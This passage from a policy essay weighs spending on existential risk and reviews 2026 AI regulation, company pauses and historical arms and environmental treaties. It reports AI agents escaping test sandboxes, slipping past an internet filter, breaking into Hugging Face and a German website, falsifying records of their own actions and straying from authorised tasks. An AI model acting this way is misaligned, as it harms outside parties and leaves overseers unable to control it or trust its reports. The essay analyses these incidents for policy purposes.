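If *r*′ is one in 10,000, removing the same 0.4-point risk is worth about 33 trillion years of life. The dispute therefore depends on *r*′, the risk in later centuries. Thorstad considers the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall sharply weak. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile AI that could follow people there. Another suggestion is that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect people from every other danger, but this assumes that the most disputed problem in the field, how to make such a system behave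 well, can be solved.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. It sounds tiny, but its size depends on which risk it refers to. A policy can't add a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years unless humanity's chance of lasting that long is at least one in 100 million afterwards. A billion years is 10 million centuries, and

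(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8 only if *r* is below about 0.000002

The average risk would have to stay under two in a million per century, about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Even if Bostrom means a reduction in the risk over the next century alone, the 10^16 lives follow only if humanity is almost perfectly safe afterwards, which is the assumption in question.

A longtermist can also reply that a small chance of long-lasting safety is enough. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 1% chance still gets an expected 330 billion years from removing the 0.4-point risk, more than ten times as much as from the constant-risk model. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the expected value comes from a hypothesis that this person thinks is 99% likely to be false. People who accept this reasoning need to explain why they wouldn't also act on even less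 likely hypotheses with even larger benefits.

### Spending without future people

Governments can set a budget without settling any of this, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that they should. In their view, a democracy shouldn't base its spending on the longtermist argument, because it implies that voters should accept extreme sacrifices for a small gain in the chance that humanity survives. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments undertake.

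The analysis depends on the *value of a statistical life*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use roughly this figure when deciding whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and lower existential risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 340 million Americans, that reduction would save 340,000 expected lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the cost. This calculation excludes people in other countries and people not yet born, and the benefits would still exceed the cost after a fairly heavy discount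 for arriving late.

The 0.1 points are the weak part. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates, which are far higher than those of the tournament's superforecasters, who gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.13% per decade, so the package would have to remove more than three-quarters of all the risk there is. That is hard to believe. But it doesn't have to do nearly so well to be worth its price:

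$400 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 0.012%

A reduction of 0.012 points is about a tenth of the risk the superforecasters estimated for the decade. We can therefore argue for spending more without believing Ord, but only if we believe that $400 billion would remove a tenth of a risk that nobody can measure. That is plausible for biological threats, where better vaccines and protective equipment have a known use, but much harder to judge for AI.

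In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares the danger from AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of its people. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great. Valuing a life at $10 million implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than the United States produces per person in a year, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

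Willingness to pay to remove a risk completely doesn't determine how much to spend, because money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which society divides its income between consumption and safety. More spending on safety lowers the chance of extinction, with diminishing returns, and whoever survives goes on to enjoy the future. In its simplest form, the best amount to spend is where the last dollar buys as much in safety as it costs in lost consumption:

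best spending per person per year = η × δ × value of a statistical life

Here δ is the chance of extinction in a year, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, so δ is 0.1%, and that η is 0.1. Then each person should spend $1,000 a year, a little over 1% of American output per person. The value of η is invented, but the answer is close to Jones's main result, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if people care nothing about future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion, far more than the OECD's main donors gave in total aid in 2025.

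Jones's result depends heavily on both the risk and η. The superforecasters' estimate puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at about 0.005%. With the same η, the best spending falls to about $50 per person, or $17 billion a year for the United States, which is still a huge sum for a field that employs a few thousand people. If η is close to zero because nobody knows how to make advanced AI safer, the best spending is also close to zero, however high the risk.

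The value of a statistical life may also not be reliable enough for this comparison. Economists estimate it from small choices, such as how much extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a risk they share with everyone they know. They might pay more because it could kill their children too, or less because many people find such a risk hard to take seriously. The usual figure is a reasonable starting point for a risk of a few hundredths of a percent a year. At ten or twenty percent, it implies that people would pay several times their income, which they can't do.

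### The largest problem and the next dollar

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1.2 million per expected American life saved, which is a good price by the standards of American road safety. If the package protects the whole world equally, it saves 8.2 million expected lives at about $49,000 each. That is still about ten times as expensive as a malaria programme that saves a child for $5,000, even though the danger the package addresses is among the largest in the Commission's table.

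That comparison changes with the amount of money involved. No malaria programme could spend $400 billion at $5,000 per life, because it would run out of unprotected children. The $49,000 per life is an average over a very large package. The first billion would go to the most promising projects, and if those work ten times as well as the average, they match the malaria programme. Jones's model also has diminishing returns, so the first dollars buy the most safety.

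The Commission's figures don't settle the matter either, because they don't include costs. The gap for malicious AI is about seven times the gap for cuts to health aid, which Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* puts at up to 1.5 billion DALYs. Restoring aid is therefore the better use of money if closing a given share of the aid gap costs less than a seventh as much as closing the same share of the AI gap. That seems quite likely today, since the clinics and supply chains already exist and the cuts have left them short of money. Obesity has the largest gap in the table, but closing it means changing what hundreds of millions of people eat or paying for their treatment over decades.

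If Thorstad's constant-risk model is right, counting future generations multiplies the value of preventing extinction by about fifteen, which is enough to make the $49,000 package slightly better than the malaria programme. But a child saved from malaria may also have descendants, and a fair comparison would count them too.

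## What policy has done about AI risk so far

The case for spending more on AI risk depends on whether policy can lower that risk. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states had adopted laws for the most capable AI models, US and British agencies were testing models, and six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. It is easy to show that a government has adopted a rule, harder to find out whether companies obey it, and harder still to show that obeying it prevented any harm.

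### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission, whose AI Office checks compliance, gained the power to demand documents and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

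*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. Like most of the American laws, it covers misuse and loss of control, but it also covers harms to society such as large-scale manipulation. That brings it closer to addressing structural risk, but it regulates each company separately and does little about the race between them.

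The Act had its first enforcement test in October 2026, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of how their models are used. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

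Virkkunen also said the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside testers. CSIS says the text of the Act doesn't require this. Her claim may be based on the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, which both companies have signed.

Some of AI's present harms are much simpler for the EU to police, because anyone can search an app store for a banned product, while only the developer can see most of what happens in an AI laboratory. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. People can complain to a regulator or go directly to court. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used another law to ask Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender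 violence pushback* (2026).

### US state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. California came first among the states with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, those developers must:

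- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- send that office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law therefore covers misuse and loss of control but not structural risk.

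Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The maximum EU fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million.

The law also holds each company to a framework that the company writes itself and can change, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This flexibility is probably why the law passed. CSIS finds that state bills became law when they mirrored what companies were already doing, while more demanding ones failed. One of those that failed was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

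Supporters of lighter laws have a serious argument. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

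By that standard, SB 53 has achieved little that the public can see. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of them until January 2027, and that summary will leave out names.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York removed the same requirement from their bills, so the Illinois law could produce the country's first results from compulsory evaluation.

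Whether these laws last depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them with a less strict national law. States also have to compete with companies for the few people who understand the subject. One person who contributed to the Carnegie report now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another for Anthropic and a third for OpenAI.

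### Government testing

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine models before release. It looks mainly for abilities that threaten national security, so the testing is most useful against misuse. Tests can also reveal loss of control, as the British institute AISI found when agents in its own test acted against real people.

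In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without help. The White House then considered making companies prove that such models were safe before release. The order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access. A tester who finds something alarming can warn the company and the government, but the order gives no one the power to stop the release.

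The government did use compulsion once. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This shows that Washington can restrict a model within days. But the directive only covered who could use the models, so it gave no protection against an agent that escapes from its developer's own test.

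### Company thresholds

Most leading developers have set capability thresholds for themselves. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests each new model for them, and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. These policies address misuse and, to a lesser extent, loss of control. The company also runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

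In September 2026, OpenAI's thresholds changed the terms of a model's release but didn't prevent it. The company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and began releasing it two days later, at first to a limited set of customers. Only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities.

AI companies have weakened their promises to pause development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

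Anthropic's change makes sense for a company that believes its rivals are less careful. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will stop while the race is close, which is when stopping would matter most. A company can't remove this structural risk by writing a better policy for itself.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

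On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

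These pauses are the strongest evidence that companies will make real sacrifices for safety, and they dealt directly with loss of control. But the companies alone decided when to begin and end them. The September incident came after the August pause, so whatever OpenAI changed in August hadn't solved the problem, although this time the company stopped the run itself. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may well have prevented harm, but nobody can say how much without seeing what the model would have done.

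### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that monitoring, and to give the results to a committee of independent directors. The risks it lists include both misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and loss of control, such as models that get into other systems in unintended ways.

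Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The Accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

California does not require outside audits. Legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53, and the companies will come close to meeting it if they keep their word. The weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, who could lose a valuable client by being too strict. Financial auditors also have a reason to be lenient, but they work to detailed legal standards and answer to a regulator.

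Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials in October, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. The Accord's only results so far are deadlines, which the Force's members and the companies agreed on in December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board review by the same January date.

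### Which rules applied to the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of these rules because people who fear loss of control had predicted this kind of incident. The table shows what each rule would have required of OpenAI. Only the EU Act, SB 53 and computer-crime law existed at the time.

| Rule | Prevention | Disclosure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
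| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the models were in testing | Disputed for the same reason | Possible if the Act applies |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever OpenAI's own framework promised | Not required, according to the state | Up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI broke its framework |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly outside audits and a means of shutdown | Required, in its author's view | None, because it never became law |
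| US computer-crime law | None in advance | None | Unlikely without human intent |
| White House Accord (signed later) | Controls against unexpected access to other systems | None to the public | None |

The EU Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some lawyers think it didn't apply. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would apply to the escape but not to the careless test that made it possible. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, a few weeks after the attack. By mid-October, the Commission had found no breach, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

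A California state official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's reporting categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

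The law's exclusion for safety evaluations is narrower than KQED and Mission Local report. Both say it covers incidents during these evaluations, but it covers only deception, and only in tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, and METR later found that some of them had falsified records of their own actions. One could reasonably argue that the falsification was reportable deception, though the state could reply that small falsifications don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official gave his answer more than two weeks before METR published its findings.

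OpenAI could still face a penalty even if it had nothing to report. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that they evade oversight. OpenAI may have broken the law if it promised monitoring in its framework and didn't carry it out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the attack.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible but hard to confirm. A yearly audit might have revealed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests, but only if the auditor had examined internal testing as well as released products. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he feared its focus on the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security".

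Computer-crime law also fits the case badly. A Future of Life Institute researcher told KQED that the same act by a foreign state would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions. But the main US statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that.

OpenAI has since asked California to fill part of the gap by amending SB 53. The amendment would require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget also says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed was SB 1047, and legislators didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025. The amendment is a good one because it would have required OpenAI to monitor the tests that led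 to the attack.

### Whether companies obey

Anyone can check whether a developer has met its duty to publish a safety framework, and Virkkunen says OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's first questions. There is much less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

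Disclosure of AI incidents has mostly depended on companies' willingness to report them, so a developer's silence has been poor evidence that nothing went wrong. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that their models had escaped from tests. By October, Virkkunen was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. Journalists discovered that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May.

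Even the best inquiry had large gaps. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face attack, could study only 18 days of events and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). That could reveal whether companies misled people about their safety practices, though a company that made few promises would have less to fear.

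### Whether the rules prevent harm

Nobody has shown that an AI law has prevented a catastrophe, which is unsurprising because the laws are new and the events they aim to prevent are rare. The closest thing to a measured effect is OpenAI's report that its models could be far less prone to break-ins under ordinary customer settings, which no law had required.

Researchers have therefore asked experts to estimate the effect of safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that people cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists estimated this chance for the present and for a world in which AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory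 problems.

They also judged how much two safeguards would help. Under the first, AI companies would keep such models closed and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous help. Under the second, firms that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders and customers. The table shows the median specialist's estimates. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, assuming the yearly chance *p* stays the same.

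| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches that level | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI at that level, without the safeguards | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI at that level, with the safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

On these figures, AI makes such an epidemic five times as likely, and the safeguards remove almost all of the increase. This is encouraging for people who think policy can manage misuse. Screening DNA orders would help even if a dangerous model were freely available.

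But the figures are judgements, not effects measured in a country that had tried the two safeguards. The same people estimated both the danger and how well the safeguards would work, so if they exaggerated how much AI helps an attacker, they also exaggerated how much harm the safeguards prevent. Most of them have already misjudged how fast AI would progress. They expected it to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but according to the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

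Governments won't be able to correct the estimates quickly from experience. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5%, and 96% if it is 0.4%. A government that adopted both safeguards and then went ten years without such an epidemic would have learned very little about whether they had worked.

The experts were also judging a stronger policy than legislators have adopted. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it manages the risk of biological weapons, but it doesn't require closed models or the screening of DNA orders. Wiener himself points out that people can already download and modify countless open models, many from other countries.

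### Proposals to slow or stop development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

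Resident evaluators could fix one fault in the Hugging Face inquiry, because they would see how a company behaves before an incident as well as after. Coordination on speed is more important, because it is the only one of Amodei's steps that companies could take together to ease the race between them. It is also much harder, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has already warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

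More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. Wiener and other state legislators called for something similar on 3 September, though he doesn't support a complete pause. His campaign for Congress has received hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatures show that many people who know the technology well are worried, but a call to slow down has no effect until someone decides who must slow down, by how much, and who will check.

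In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so the treaty would put those chips under international monitoring. Nobody could run more than a set number of chips unmonitored, and they suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient training, because it would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, the other countries would have to be willing to destroy the data centre.

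Such a treaty would address both loss of control and the race that drives it, which no existing rule does. It would do less about misuse, because models already downloaded would remain available. It would also mean giving up whatever medicines and other benefits more capable AI might bring, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that people who put older problems first already fear. These losses and risks are defensible if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but much harder to defend if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right.

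No major government has adopted the plan. Trump has ruled out even ordinary federal regulation of AI, although Uuk reports that officials in Brussels were looking to some kind of global agreement after the US midterm elections. A limit on chips would at least be easier to verify than most of today's rules, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. By contrast, outsiders had no way of knowing that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software.

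## How AI policy compares with policy on older problems

AI laws are too new to have a record of success or failure. Governments have worked for decades on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, climate change and infectious disease. Their results range from near-complete success to failure to stop a problem from getting worse. The reasons for those differences suggest what AI policy could achieve.

### Four records

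The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of any global environmental treaty. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments have since phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty covers. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

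Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Spray-can makers already had cheap replacements, and the prospect of legal limits gave DuPont and its rivals a reason to develop and sell substitutes for the CFCs used in refrigerators. Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which suggests that governments will act on an uncertain danger if acting is cheap.

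Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Detection took about six years, but it didn't require entering Chinese factories, because air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Nuclear arms control has a more mixed record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Treaties account for part of the fall. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. But the two countries also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty, because the Cold War was ending and they had far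 more than they needed. The cuts have reduced the damage a nuclear war could do more clearly than they have reduced the probability of one, and 12,000 warheads could still kill much of humanity.

Most of the treaties are now gone. New START, the last pact limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). China wants the other two to cut first (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to no cuts and set no timetable for negotiating any (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic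 nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026).

Climate policy has lowered projections of future warming more than it has cut current emissions. In 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, the research group Climate Action Tracker projected that the policies of the time would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2025, its projection had fallen to about 2.6°C. That drop matters a great deal, but the agreement isn't the only reason for it. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese factories that predate Paris. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025.

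Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, because every country burns them and many depend on income from selling them. A country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

Disease control has produced a complete success, the eradication of smallpox, and several partial ones. Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, when the WHO stepped up its campaign against it. The last natural case occurred ten years later. Health workers had a cheap vaccine that survived heat, and no animals carried the virus. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people around them.

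Polio lacks one of those conditions. Yearly cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, but most infected people have no symptoms, so the virus can spread unseen. War and distrust of vaccinators have also kept it circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these records. The table also gives a rough judgement for advanced AI.

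| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Climate | Smallpox | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | None | Chips and leading models only |
| Cheap substitute or remedy | Yes | No | Increasingly | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can check | Yes | Missiles more than warheads | Mostly | Yes | Chips more than software |
| Little to lose by cooperating | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |

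The best reason for optimism about AI is that so few companies produce advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. CFC production was less concentrated. This concentration makes it easier to control who can train the largest models, but a finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. A company that hands over a copy of its model still has the model, unlike a country that gives up a missile.

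Using this bottleneck against a rival may also end it, by pushing the rival to build its own supply. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of them as they try to build their own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks they are "probably many years behind". If they catch up, a future treaty would have to cover two chip industries instead of one.

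No cheap, safer technology can fully replace general-purpose AI. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold. People who buy AI want a system that can plan, write software and act by itself, and those same abilities make it dangerous. Narrow systems could replace some of it. A model that only predicts protein shapes can help design medicines and can't run a cyberattack, though it could still help somebody design a toxin. But narrow systems can't do the general office work and programming that companies are paying for.

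Verification matters more when cheating pays more. Suppose that *d* is the chance of catching a country that breaks an agreement, *G* is what it gains if nobody notices, and *L* is what it loses if somebody does. Cheating pays if

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

To deter a cheat who would gain as much by escaping detection as they would lose by being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching them, and if the gain is nine times the loss, they need a better than 90% chance. An illegal CFC factory could make a modest profit, but a country that secretly built a much more capable AI might expect a decisive military and economic advantage. An AI treaty would therefore need unusually good inspection.

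Inspectors would need to count chips and also find out who is using them and for what. A company in one country can rent computing power in another, so an inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted this kind of remote access because Chinese companies could use it to get round the limits on buying chips.

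Restraining AI means giving up some of its benefits, but rivals share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from an AI system that escaped everyone's control, or from a terrorist's virus. They disagree about who should make concessions to prevent such outcomes. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. For China, a freeze would lock in its disadvantage, much as a cap on warheads would.

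Nuclear arms control is the best comparison for the race between states to build advanced AI. Both involve a few hostile powers, a technology with military value and a physical ingredient that inspectors can count. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI is sold for profit by competing private companies, and some AI models can be downloaded. Warhead numbers also kept rising for four decades after the first bomb, which is discouraging for people who expect advanced AI soon.

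Disease control is the better model for policy on AI misuse. A government can watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccines without knowing who might start an epidemic. The comparison fails when someone is deliberately trying to defeat the defences, which was not a problem in vaccinating against smallpox.

Policy to protect the ozone layer has had the most hopeful result, but it is probably the least suitable model for AI because its success depended so much on replacements for the chemicals that damaged it. Climate policy resembles AI policy in the money at stake, but partial progress on climate still helps because each tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage. A partly enforced ban on superintelligence may prevent no harm if one developer builds it anyway.

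Chatonsky nevertheless proposes a UN body for AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The new body would be independent of the AI companies and report perhaps every six months. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, so part of his proposal exists. Better shared knowledge would help settle some disputes about the danger, but it doesn't determine who bears the cost of acting. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments set up the IPCC in 1988.

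### Whether rivalry and inequality must come first

Rival governments have cooperated against shared dangers while they were still rivals. History therefore doesn't support the strong form of the claim, sometimes made by people who see AI risk as a human problem, that governments must first reduce the rivalry and inequality behind it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They also worked together against smallpox, in a global campaign that the Soviet Union had proposed. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign at the WHO.

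An international agreement can fail if nobody verifies compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, including smallpox weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. A promise not to build dangerous AI would be easy to break in the same way, since a secret training run may be harder to spot than a weapons plant.

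Agreements can also collapse when relations worsen. The 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019, and New START lapsed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These cases support a weaker version of the claim, that agreements would last longer if there were less rivalry. They don't justify delaying agreements until rivalry eases, because the missiles that inspectors watched being destroyed in the 1980s stayed destroyed after the treaty ended.

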